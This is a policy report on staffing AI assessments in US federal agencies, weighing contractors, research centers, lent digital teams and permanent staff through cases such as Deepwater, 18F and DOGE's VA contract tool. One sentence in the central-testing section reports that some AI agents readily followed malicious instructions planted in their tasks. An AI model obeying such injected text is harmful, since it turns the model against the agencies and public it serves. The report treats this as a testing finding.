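Officials on a VA project that uses AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, had trouble getting the experts they needed to oversee a vendor that detects unusual network activity, which delayed the work.

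At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), by contrast, staff could judge a vendor's model well enough, but the agency didn't preserve what they learned or secure the rights it needed. FEMA bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem. FEMA kept the vendor for another year, so other staff who used the contract may not have known about it. FEMA had also failed to obtain the right to share the model's output with state and federal partners. To save time, it bought another system, which helps draft hazard mitigation plans, through an existing contract, and then couldn't require the vendor to do further testing. Homeland Security has since retired both systems.

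Two other cases count against the erosion argument. In January 2023 the VA retired a contractor's system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The system had not yet gone into production, and officials had concluded that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The Defense Department's Maven program, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, got better at managing contractors while relying on them heavily. Its early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. Officials later added performance measures and brought in computer scientists, engineers and testers.

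GAO's study can't show what caused the shortage of experts. All 13 acquisitions involved outside vendors, so GAO had no in-house projects to compare them with, and it did not track expertise over time. NIST officials also told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. Some of the expertise agencies lack may therefore not exist anywhere, in which case reliance on contractors didn't erode it.

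### What road building shows about expertise

Highway departments offer better data, because every state resurfaces roads and the cost per mile is fairly easy to compare. Private companies do the paving, but either a state's own engineers or hired consultants may draw up the plans. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed highway officials and road builders across the 50 states and matched their answers to project costs. States that reported more concern about consultant costs paid almost 20 percent more, or about $70,000 per lane-mile, for each standard deviation (a measure of how much states typically differ) of added concern. States with more highway employees per resident paid 16 percent less for each standard deviation.

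The survey also suggests why. Many road builders complained about poor plans drawn by consultants. If a plan lacks detail, builders bid higher to cover their risk, and the state may have to renegotiate later. Each additional contract change was associated with about $25,000 more in costs per lane-mile. These results are consistent with states losing the ability to specify the work they want. But the survey measured concern about consultants, not how much work they did, and people in expensive states have more to complain about. Liscow and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation.

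Their research in California comes closer to doing so. In *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025) linked about 1,700 highway projects to personnel records. They estimated an engineer's quality from the difference between the engineer's actual pay and the pay predicted by job title and year. Costs were 14 percent lower, or $384,000 on the median project, when the engineer in charge of the whole project was at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th. A better construction supervisor reduced total costs only if the project also had a good engineer in overall charge, apparently because planning and bidding decisions had already limited what the supervisor could do.

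The researchers also found that when the share of a district's engineers who retired rose by one percentage point, average project costs rose by 4.3 percent and projects took nearly 12 days longer. The estimated effect on the median project's cost was about half as large and may have been due to chance, so a few expensive projects could account for much of the increase in average cost. The researchers did not test whether using consultants had led anyone to retire.

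### What competence is worth to federal agencies

Competence also seems to matter in federal contracting. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 96 bureaus in 23 federal agencies from 2010 to 2015. It measures competence with a government survey in which employees rate the quality of their unit's work. Competent bureaus often take on harder contracts, so a simple comparison of bureaus would be misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, yet their contracts had more delays and cost overruns than those of the VA and the Justice Department, which had the lowest ratings.

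To get around this problem, they looked at what happened after relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff died, because such deaths can weaken a bureau for reasons unrelated to how hard its contracts are. They estimated that a bureau one standard deviation more competent would have 23 percent fewer days of delay, 29 percent smaller budget overruns and about half as many renegotiations. If every bureau had matched one near the top tenth, overruns would have fallen by $2.6 billion a year.

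These estimates assume that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent, but it could also leave a contract without a manager for months. Decarolis and colleagues also found signs that cooperation within an office matters more than individual skills or incentives. If so, an agency might not recover its judgment by hiring one good data scientist. Their study, like the California research, shows that losing competence is expensive, but not that contracting causes the loss.

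### Consultants in English hospitals

English public hospitals provide a more direct test of what consultants do to the organizations that hire them. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers nearly all the trusts that ran acute-care hospitals from 2009–10 to 2012–13, between 120 and 128 each year. The trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants. The study compared this spending with what each trust paid to treat a similar mix of patients, adjusting for differences such as size, location and past efficiency. Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Consulting had no detectable effect on patients' ratings of their care.

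The size of the effect is unclear. Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated that each £100,000 spent on consultants added about £880 to a trust's costs, which is trivial. They also estimated a 0.1-point rise on an index where one point represents 1 percent of average unit costs, which would be around £325,000 for a trust with average total spending of about £325 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

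The researchers found little sign that struggling hospitals simply hire more consultants. Past consulting predicted later inefficiency, while a separate test found no significant effect of efficiency on consulting. *A consultancy habit?*, a February 2021 PolicyBristol briefing by some of the same researchers, reported that trusts which had used consultants heavily went on doing so even when efficiency didn't improve. The biggest users had relatively more managers and were not the worst performers, which makes it less likely that they hired consultants because they lacked people to run things. But neither study measured whether the managers' own skills declined. Trusts may have kept hiring consultants out of habit, because the firms were good at selling, or because new projects came up.

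### HealthCare.gov

The launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, shows how an agency can lose control of work it divides among many companies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies. According to FedScoop's account of an inspector general's report, CMS did not choose a lead integrator, responsible for making the parts work together, until after the October 2013 launch. CMS had assumed that CGI Federal, which was building the largest part, was doing that job, but CGI Federal disagreed.

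CMS also had trouble tracking costs and progress. It first valued the six key contracts at $464 million and later revised that to $824 million, according to *CMS failed to fully vet contractors, OIG says* in Becker's Hospital Review. The inspector general reviewed 20 contracts and found that management errors had let some contractor delays go unnoticed, Healthcare Dive reported.

For a longer case study, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. It concluded that the most critical failure was a lack of clear leadership. It also found that officials spent so long on policy that they left too little time to build the site, and that they failed to act on warnings, some of them from contractors. In the spring of 2013, McKinsey consultants told officials that the schedule didn't allow enough time for testing and that nobody had clear authority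 over the whole project.

Four days before the launch, the head of CMS, Marilyn Tavenner, signed a memo authorizing the site to operate. According to the memo, parts of the system had not gone through security testing, and the resulting uncertainty could count as a high risk. She therefore knew more about what she was approving than Ortiz did when he approved the benefits system, but both faced a launch date that made it hard to refuse.

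CMS's response fits the last step of the erosion argument, because it hired one of its existing contractors to integrate the work. The rest of the argument fits less well, because CMS had never built an insurance marketplace before, and the inspector general did not conclude that earlier outsourcing had destroyed skills CMS once had. Contractors and federal staff later repaired the site together, so management could improve while CMS still used contractors heavily.

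### The Coast Guard's Deepwater program

In June 2002, the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as the integrator for Deepwater, a program to replace or modernize its ships, aircraft and communications. The Coast Guard expected the program to cost $17 billion over 30 years. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (2004), the company had to identify what equipment would meet the Coast Guard's missions and also deliver it. The contractor was therefore helping to define needs that it would profit from meeting.

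The two parent companies were also the main subcontractors, and they alone decided whether to hold competitions for equipment or supply it themselves. In 2004, GAO found that the Coast Guard had not measured the level of competition or held the integrator accountable for achieving it.

In the best-known failure, the contractor lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, and their hulls buckled. The Coast Guard withdrew all eight in late 2006 after spending nearly $100 million. The Coast Guard's own engineers also warned that the structure of the National Security Cutter, the program's largest new ship, might not last as long as planned. In 2007 the Homeland Security inspector general found that the contract had left those engineers in a mostly advisory role and that the program had started construction without resolving their concerns.

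The Coast Guard still employed people who could judge the design, but it had given the contractor too much authority and then failed to act on its engineers' advice. Contrary to the erosion argument, its problems did not begin with a loss of expertise. An agency could make the same mistake with AI by hiring excellent data scientists and signing a contract that lets the vendor ignore them.

The program's budget baseline was $24.2 billion by April 2007, when the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the lead role. GAO reported that by 2009 the Coast Guard had done so by narrowing the company's contract and giving the work to its own offices. Rebuilding took longer, and according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2010), the agency was still trying to meet its staffing needs and some equipment had no revised cost baseline.

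The program's troubles continued under federal control. The Coast Guard began building a later ship, the Offshore Patrol Cutter, before a critical technology was ready. The redesign that followed contributed to a delay of almost four years for the first ship, according to GAO's *Coast Guard Acquisitions* (2024). One agency's history can't show whether the Coast Guard never fully recovered the expertise it needed or shipbuilding is difficult whoever manages it.

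### Pay, hiring and learning from contractors

Agencies may rely on contractors because they already lack skilled staff. Liscow argues in *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* that government pay has not kept up with private pay, that staffing has not kept up with the workload, and that governments have increasingly privatized the work. In California, the average engineer in charge of a highway project receives about $154,000 a year in salary and benefits, while senior private engineers make $210,000 to $380,000, according to Liscow and colleagues. The pay gap for AI specialists is probably wider. Slow hiring worsens the shortage, since a good candidate may take another job while an agency processes the application.

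Both accounts could be true. An agency that can't hire engineers brings in contractors, and its remaining engineers then spend their days managing contracts, which makes the job less attractive to candidates. In that case, the agency would have to offer engineering work as well as higher pay to solve the problem.

Contractors can also teach agency staff. *Lessons learned* (2025), a review by Britain's National Audit Office, advises departments to write skills transfer into contracts and to make it continuous, rather than a handover of documents at the end. Sometimes civil servants learn enough that the department doesn't need to hire consultants for that skill again. The auditors couldn't say how often this happens, because the British government collects data on what it spends on consultants but not on how it uses them.

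OMB memo M-25-22 tells agencies to encourage bidders on AI contracts to offer knowledge transfer. Encouragement may not be enough, because a contractor loses future business if it teaches an agency to do the work itself. The agency should pay for the teaching separately and check afterward that its staff can do the work.

### The case for contractors

The importance of practice is also the best argument for contractors. Suppose an agency needs someone to test speech recognition software for three weeks a year. A specialist it hires will do other work for the remaining 49 weeks and may get rusty. A company can send the same specialist to a dozen agencies, and the specialist will learn from every system. For rare skills, contracting may therefore preserve the government's access to expertise that would otherwise decay.

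Contractors can also point out that they often fill gaps they didn't create. Emma Carroll, a consultant at Source Global Research, said in City AM's *Why Labour can’t kick Whitehall’s consultancy habit* that much of Britain's public spending on consultants goes to complex work for which the public sector has few people. Refusing to hire contractors doesn't produce employees who can do the work, and an agency with neither would assess its AI badly or not at all.

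Officials who use consultants generally like the results. In the National Audit Office's survey, 86 percent of respondents said consultants made a valuable contribution, and 40 percent called it extremely valuable. But the auditors sent the survey to commercial teams and people responsible for hiring consultants, who have some reason to defend their purchases. The British consulting industry's association has claimed that clients get back £6 for every £1 they spend. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that such figures tend to be based on clients' own opinions.

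The argument about practice is persuasive for tests that an agency seldom needs, but weaker for questions that come up with every system, such as which errors would hurt the agency's own claimants most. The number of AI uses an agency has also matters. The VA has at least 90 deployed high-impact uses, enough to keep a team of assessors busy. NASA has reported only one, so it would do better to borrow an assessor from another agency or hire a contractor, as long as someone at NASA understands the use well enough to question the results.

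### Losing staff and consultants together

In 2025 the Trump administration cut federal staff and consulting contracts. That November, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 317,000 employees had left the government during the year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce. These totals don't show how many of the people who left could have evaluated an AI system. Some technical agencies lost a larger share. CISA, which had already told GAO that it lacked access to data scientists and security experts, lost nearly a third of its roughly 3,400 employees that year.

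In February 2025, GSA asked agencies to review their contracts with ten large consulting firms that were due to receive more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended contracts he valued at $5.1 billion, including some with Accenture, Deloitte and Booz Allen Hamilton, and ordered a plan to bring information technology consulting in-house. His deputy's memo favoring privatization of work that is not inherently governmental came out the same month. Booz Allen said in May that it would cut about 2,500 jobs. The dollar figures overstate what agencies gave up, because a contract's stated value often includes money the agency might never have spent.

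The two cuts could eventually help test the erosion argument. If contractors had been crowding out federal experts, agencies that lost contractors should start to rebuild their own teams. If low pay and slow hiring were the main problem, the work would go undone or return to contractors. But the staff cuts make the results harder to interpret, because an agency under pressure to shrink can't easily hire replacements for its consultants.

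California's retirements suggest that losing many experienced people at once could be costly. But the 4.3 percent estimate shouldn't be multiplied by the federal losses, because it comes from ordinary retirements of highway engineers, and nobody knows whether the effect stays proportional when a tenth of a workforce leaves in one year.

### How much of this applies to AI assessment

Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how much an agency's judgment declines because contractors do its work. The strongest studies measure the value of competent staff, and the hospital studies measure how using consultants affects efficiency. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that losing experts does an agency more than minor harm, but not that contracting usually drives them away.

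The erosion argument also needs adjusting for AI, because most agencies have few experienced AI assessors to lose. The greater danger is that they will never develop any, because contractors will do the assessments from the start and employees will learn only how to approve them. Bad AI assessments are also harder to notice. A highway department finds out when a project goes over budget, but a benefits agency may never learn that its system wrongly delayed thousands of claims. An agency's judgment could therefore be poor for years before anyone noticed.

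An agency with few experts should probably use them early. A study of projects in California found that the engineer who oversaw a project from the planning stage influenced its cost more than the one who supervised construction. For AI, this would mean having the agency's best people write the requirements, choose the test data and work through the thresholds with the responsible official before a vendor starts work. This is only an analogy, since nobody has done a similar study of AI contracts.

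An agency could also measure its own ability to judge. Each year it could plant 20 errors in copies of contractors' assessments, such as a missing breakdown by language or a test run on the wrong version of a system, and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 15 in the first year and 8 in the third, their judgment would be getting worse, and the agency could check whether contractors had taken over more of the work during that time. If they caught 8 in both years, the agency would have a shortage of expertise but no sign that the shortage was growing.

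## What in-house digital teams can and cannot replace

An agency that is short of experts can insource AI assessment, which means moving the work from contractors to government employees. A central office could lend the agency a team for a few months, the agency could recruit its own staff, or one government laboratory could test systems for all agencies. The government has some experience with each approach, though most of it comes from building websites and software rather than judging AI.

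### The US Digital Service and 18F

In 2014 President Obama set up the US Digital Service (USDS) inside OMB, after a group of technologists helped repair HealthCare.gov. GSA started 18F the same year. Both recruited engineers, designers and product managers, mostly from private companies, and sent small teams to help agencies with websites, online forms and other public services.

USDS and 18F differed mainly in how they were funded. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2021), USDS paid for its core work from its own appropriation, so it could choose urgent projects even at agencies with small budgets. 18F worked for agencies that asked for help, and it had to recover its costs from them. In April 2021, USDS had 180 employees and 18F had about 120. Congress had just given USDS $200 million in a pandemic relief law, on top of its regular budget of $8 million for that year.

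USDS hired people for two years, with an option for two more. 18F began the same way, but in 2019 it started moving to four-year terms that it could extend to eight, because replacing people who left took too many resources.

18F also helped agencies buy technology. For example, it wrote a request for proposals for a child welfare data system at the Department of Health and Human Services. In 2016, its director hoped it could eventually stop building software and focus on teaching agencies to buy and build their own. For AI, help with buying may be more valuable than building software for agencies, since an agency that can specify what it needs is better able to reject a system that doesn't provide it.

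### Results and how far to trust them

By its own account, USDS helped relaunch the Social Security Administration's website, after which customer satisfaction rose 53 percent. It also says it found infrastructure savings for the agency, which it projected at $285 million over five years. These figures don't show what would have happened without USDS's work.

More than 400,000 eligible children in 29 states regained Medicaid coverage after USDS staff found and fixed a technical error. Some states' systems had checked whether a whole household still qualified instead of checking each person, so a child could lose coverage because a parent earned too much, even though children qualify at higher incomes. This result is the most relevant to AI impact assessments, which ought to catch this kind of mistake before launch.

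Clients were mostly satisfied in a survey for GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016). Managers of 23 projects with 18F were satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied, while nine managers were satisfied with USDS and none were dissatisfied. But managers of nine projects across the two programs gave no answer. A manager's satisfaction is also weaker evidence of good work by an assessor than by a web designer, since Ortiz would have been satisfied with an assessor who told him that the benefits system was ready.

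GAO also criticized how both programs measured their performance. 18F responded by setting six goals with targets and reporting results against them. USDS set targets for recruiting and for its major projects but not for its other goals, and argued that it made more sense to evaluate each project separately. OMB said in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would take no further action on GAO's recommendations. USDS's argument was reasonable because its projects had little in common, but without measures for the whole program, Congress had no good way to tell whether USDS was worth its budget or was choosing the right projects. In fiscal year 2023, USDS received more than 100 requests and took on 49 engagements.

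### 18F's finances and security

18F never consistently covered its costs. It grew from 33 employees in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016 and had lost $31.66 million by mid-2016, according to the GSA inspector general's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). Its managers repeatedly overestimated revenue. For fiscal year 2016 they projected $84 million, but after nine months 18F had earned less than $28 million.

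18F lost money partly because its staff spent only 48 percent of their hours on work they could bill to clients, according to its timesheets. The rest went to leave, training, meetings and internal projects. At that rate, a full-time employee bills about 1,000 hours a year, which brings in about $205,000 at 18F's top price of $205 an hour. The highest-paid engineers earned about $160,000, and 18F also had to cover benefits, managers and office costs. GSA's leaders responded that many of the agency's new programs lose money at first. 18F's losses fell to $0.6 million in fiscal year 2019 but rose to $3.2 million in 2020.

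A team that has to bill its clients has some of a contractor's motives. If 18F had assessed AI systems, a blunt report could have lost it the next project. USDS was better protected because most of its money didn't come from the agencies it helped.

Borrowing a government team could also be slow. 18F's agreements with agencies took 35 to 65 days to complete, and its staff sometimes started work before then. In half of the 202 agreements the inspector general reviewed, the period of work began before everyone had signed.

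The more serious criticism concerned security. GSA OIG (2017) found that GSA had not approved 86 percent of the software 18F was using, and that none of 18F's 18 information systems had proper authorization throughout the 13 months under review. 18F had created its own approval process, and its director of infrastructure had appointed himself security officer. The inspector general also blamed GSA's chief information officer for failing to make 18F comply.

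In Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017), an anonymous 18F employee said the inspector general's findings had "nothing to do with security" and a great deal to do with compliance. The employee added that the inspector general's office had not assessed the quality of 18F's own process, and that this process might have been better than GSA's. Even so, the people who wanted to use the systems had put themselves in charge of approving them. OMB's M-25-21 addresses a similar conflict of interest by requiring a reviewer who did not help develop the AI, and this rule is as necessary for in-house teams as for vendors.

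### The US DOGE Service and the end of 18F

On January 20, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14158 renamed the US Digital Service (USDS) the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran at first. The order also had agencies set up their own DOGE teams, and a second order in February required them to consult those teams when reviewing contracts, grants and real estate. The office's focus shifted from fixing public services to cutting spending. That February, the office, which had once reported 230 employees, dismissed about 40 of its original staff, and another 21 resigned in protest.

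The January order scheduled DOGE's temporary organization to end on July 4, 2026, but set no end date for the renamed service. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. The National Design Studio, which the White House created in August 2025, now does some of the website work that USDS used to do.

GSA closed 18F on the night of February 28, 2025, dismissing about 85 people according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025), or around 90 according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). In an email obtained by Federal News Network (*After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, 2025), the GSA official Thomas Shedd called the office "non-critical" and cited an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", although 18F was an in-house alternative to consultants. Heckman's *GSA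 shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE* (2025) reported that 80 former employees appealed that May, arguing that DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that the government had ignored its own layoff rules.

Policy Letter 11-01 uses "critical" in a different sense, to describe work an agency needs in order to keep control of its mission. 18F's client agencies may have needed its help for that purpose, but each would have been judging its own capability, and none of them decided whether 18F survived. An agency that borrows experts from another agency can lose them because of the other agency's budget.

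The Homeland Security AI Corps was an attempt to keep such experts inside one department. DHS announced in February 2024 that it would hire 50 AI specialists and introduced the first ten that June. The corps was part of a wider federal AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. There appears to be little public information on what happened to the corps after the change of administration, including how many members remain.

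### The US Tech Force

OPM launched the largest current program, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It recruits mainly early-career technologists to work in agencies for two years, at expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort. It had hired about 200 by late May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). About 500 were working at agencies by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

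Old hiring problems seem to have slowed the new program. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained about slow onboarding. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that veterans' preference, which gives eligible veterans an advantage in federal hiring, had made hiring difficult. GSA temporarily placed him on leave after the post. OPM says it will reach its goal, and Kupor plans more recruiting for particular departments, similar to NASA Force, which began in March.

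Short terms are a disadvantage in work that depends on knowing a program well. If a new assessor needs six months to learn how an agency handles claims, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only an eighth of a four-year one. In an interview that OPM published, Kupor said the government relies very heavily on contractors and wants to keep talent for the long term, but he expects many recruits to move to private companies after two years.

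About 25 technology companies are partners in the program, and OPM plans a job fair for members who finish. An engineer could test a company's model and later meet its recruiters at the fair. Federal ethics law bars employees from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but it doesn't cover an engineer who only hopes for an offer. Partner companies will also send some of their workers to fill temporary government roles, according to FedScoop. Those workers will probably return to their companies, so agencies should keep them out of assessments of products made by their employers or their employers' competitors.

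A short fellowship can lead to a longer government career. The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, placed 95 percent of its first graduates in permanent civil service jobs at 15 agencies, according to GSA (2024). That class was small and graduated before the cuts of 2025. In July, Robles (2026) reported on a larger class in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*.

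### A government engineer's list of contracts

Replacing contractors with public employees does not guarantee better judgment. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a tool that used language models to pick VA contracts for cancellation. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code, he had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version on his second day. The tool picked more than 2,000 contracts, which it labeled "MUNCHABLE".

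The tool made basic errors. Lavingia had the models read only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, because he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases.

The instructions were also poor. Lavingia told the models to spare "direct patient care" but gave them little information about what hospitals need to provide it. ProPublica found that the tool had flagged internet service for VA offices and maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It recommended canceling the lift contract without extracting any details about it. It flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that VA staff could easily do the work, while the VA was under a hiring freeze.

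VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the review, calling it a "commonsense precedent," and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times before canceling or reducing a contract. Lavingia admitted mistakes but said that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. That doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations, since the reviewers may have had other reasons.

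There is reason to doubt how much review took place. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters. Many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee later counted 655 canceled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, according to ProPublica. The best reason to reserve decisions for officials is that they are accountable for them, but that reason is weak if nobody can find out which official decided.

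DOGE's published savings had similar problems. DOGE claimed to have saved $1.76 billion by ending a military health technology contract, but GAO found that the government had never terminated or reduced it, according to Defense News (2026). Defense health officials had explained the work to DOGE, which agreed to leave the contract alone. GAO found no evidence that DOGE ever corrected the claim.

Neither case shows that a contractor would have done better. A consulting firm with the same deadline and the same older model might have produced the same list, and it could also have had a financial interest in which contracts survived. Still, an agency shouldn't accept an assessment just because a federal employee wrote it. An in-house assessor needs the same expertise, time and access as a contractor's reviewer. Lavingia had hardly any time and no knowledge of the VA.

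### Central testing services

An agency can avoid some hiring if another part of the government, such as a shared laboratory, tests AI for it. Suppose 40 agencies want to use the same chatbot and a thorough technical test takes 500 hours. Testing it once instead of 40 times would save 19,500 hours, and the laboratory could afford specialists that few agencies would employ.

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a platform where agency staff can try models from several companies and compare their performance. GSA also evaluates the models for problems such as hateful output. This testing helps an agency choose a model, but it doesn't cover how the agency then uses it. The same model might summarize meeting notes at one agency and help rank disability claims at another.

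The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tests models, mainly for security. GAO describes CAISI's job as evaluating security with agencies and companies and developing methods that others can use. In September 2025, CAISI reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. An agency should know this before it lets an AI agent read email from the public. The result does not show whether the agent would treat claimants with disabilities fairly.

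NIST's face recognition tests are more relevant to rights, because they measure how error rates vary with sex, age and region of birth. But they can't show what happens to a person after a false match, which depends on whether an officer makes an arrest or looks for more evidence.

Britain's Incubator for AI, a government team founded in 2023, builds tools for public bodies and tries them out in real work. One of them, Consult, sorts public responses to government proposals by theme. In 2025 the team compared Consult's results with officials' own sorting of more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and found them similar. The trial tested a particular use, though mainly for accuracy and time saved. The incubator was also checking its own product, so under M-25-21 its developers could not serve as the independent reviewers.

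None of the three services therefore routinely assesses how one agency's use of AI will affect people's safety or rights. A central laboratory could do more of this if agencies sent it their own cases and described their procedures, but its staff would then have to learn each program, which would erase much of the savings. Officials might also treat a model's presence on USAi as proof that any use of it is safe. GSA could reduce that risk by publishing what it did and did not test.

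Central services could be most useful for keeping records. GAO found in 2026 that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed to start. But the services would have to coordinate. GAO found in 2021 that USDS and 18F had published guidance on the same topics with no established way to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other.

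### Federally funded research centers

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a middle option between a vendor and a government team. Private organizations such as MITRE and RAND run these centers under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. The centers must be objective and generally may not compete with companies for federal work, so an FFRDC that assesses a vendor's AI has no rival product to promote.

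FFRDCs can be frank about the agencies they serve. Under a 2014 law, MITRE led an independent review of the VA's operations, and in 2015 it called the department's supply chain management unduly complex, duplicative and siloed, according to GAO. But Congress had required that review. An FFRDC may be gentler when its sponsor requests the assessment, because the sponsor decides at least every five years whether to renew the FFRDC's agreement. MITRE also brought in other firms, including the consultancy McKinsey, for parts of the VA study. An agency should therefore ask who will do the work and check those firms for conflicts too.

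Long agreements don't protect an FFRDC from budget cuts. MITRE announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia in 2025 after the government canceled some of its contracts.

### Four ways to staff an assessment

| | Contractor | FFRDC | Lent digital team | Permanent agency staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Market price, only when the agency needs the work | The center's costs, usually without price competition | Little or nothing if Congress pays, hourly fees if not | Salaries all year, whether or not there is work |
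| Speed | Fast under an existing contract, slow under a new one | Fast for a sponsor, slower for other agencies | Weeks or months, if a team is free | Slow to hire, then immediate |
| Expertise | Often broad, but with less knowledge of the program | Strong technically, often with long experience of the sponsor | Strong in software, less certain in AI testing or the program | Best on the program, uneven on technology |
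| Independence | Depends on what else the company sells | Nothing to sell, but relies on the sponsor for income | Nothing to sell, though members may want jobs with vendors | No sales motive, but may answer to the manager who wants the system |
| Continuity | Until the contract ends | Often decades | Usually two to four years per person | Longest, barring layoffs |
| Legal power to decide | None | None | Possible for federal employees, but normally stays with the client agency | Yes, if the agency assigns it |

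The entries on cost are the least certain, because nobody appears to have compared what the four would charge for the same AI assessment. 18F's spending gives a rough idea of the price of a lent team. Its expenses in fiscal year 2020 came to about $280,000 per employee, based on the roughly 120 employees it had the next spring.

An engineer lent by another agency may also not be eligible to conduct the review. A USDS engineer was a federal employee, so the ban on contractors performing reserved functions didn't apply, but M-25-21 calls for a reviewer "within the agency". An engineer formally detailed to the VA could probably qualify, while one who stays on GSA's staff and works for the VA under a service agreement might not. The agency can avoid this doubt by having one of its own employees conduct the review, with the engineer as an adviser. One of its own officials should also decide whether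 to accept the risk, since that official will still be responsible for the program after the lent team leaves.

### What engineers cannot supply alone

In M-25-22, OMB directs agencies buying AI to assemble a team of officials who know about civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, law, budgets and program evaluation, as well as data, technology and purchasing. USDS and the Tech Force were designed mainly to supply technologists, so even doubling the number of engineers would not supply most of the other expertise that team needs.

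The VA contract tool's errors in contract values were an engineering problem, and a newer model that read every page would probably have corrected most of them. It still might not have correctly predicted whether VA employees could take over maintenance of the ceiling lifts, or what would happen on a ward if nobody did, because the answers depend on how hospitals work and which jobs the VA can fill.

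In the Medicaid case, an engineer could have confirmed that a state's system was checking households as its designers intended, but only someone who knew the eligibility rules could see that the design was wrong. The team then needed engineers to find the affected children and repair the system.

Choosing what to measure takes the same mix of knowledge. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organization, reported on REACH VET, a model the VA was using to identify veterans at risk of suicide. The model counted being a divorced or widowed man as a risk factor but did not count military sexual trauma, which is much more common among women. A data scientist could calculate how accurate the model was for women, but clinicians and veterans' advocates were more likely to know that it left out military sexual trauma. A civil rights lawyer could advise on whether the difference in treatment was lawful.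 Program staff would have to find out whether the veterans the model identified got help.

Lee's approval of the benefits system also drew on her analyst's breakdown by language, the program staff's experience clearing held claims, and the civil rights lawyers' advice. A borrowed engineer could have replaced the analyst but not the program staff or the lawyers. If the lawyers had objected while the program staff wanted to go ahead, Lee would still have had to decide between them.
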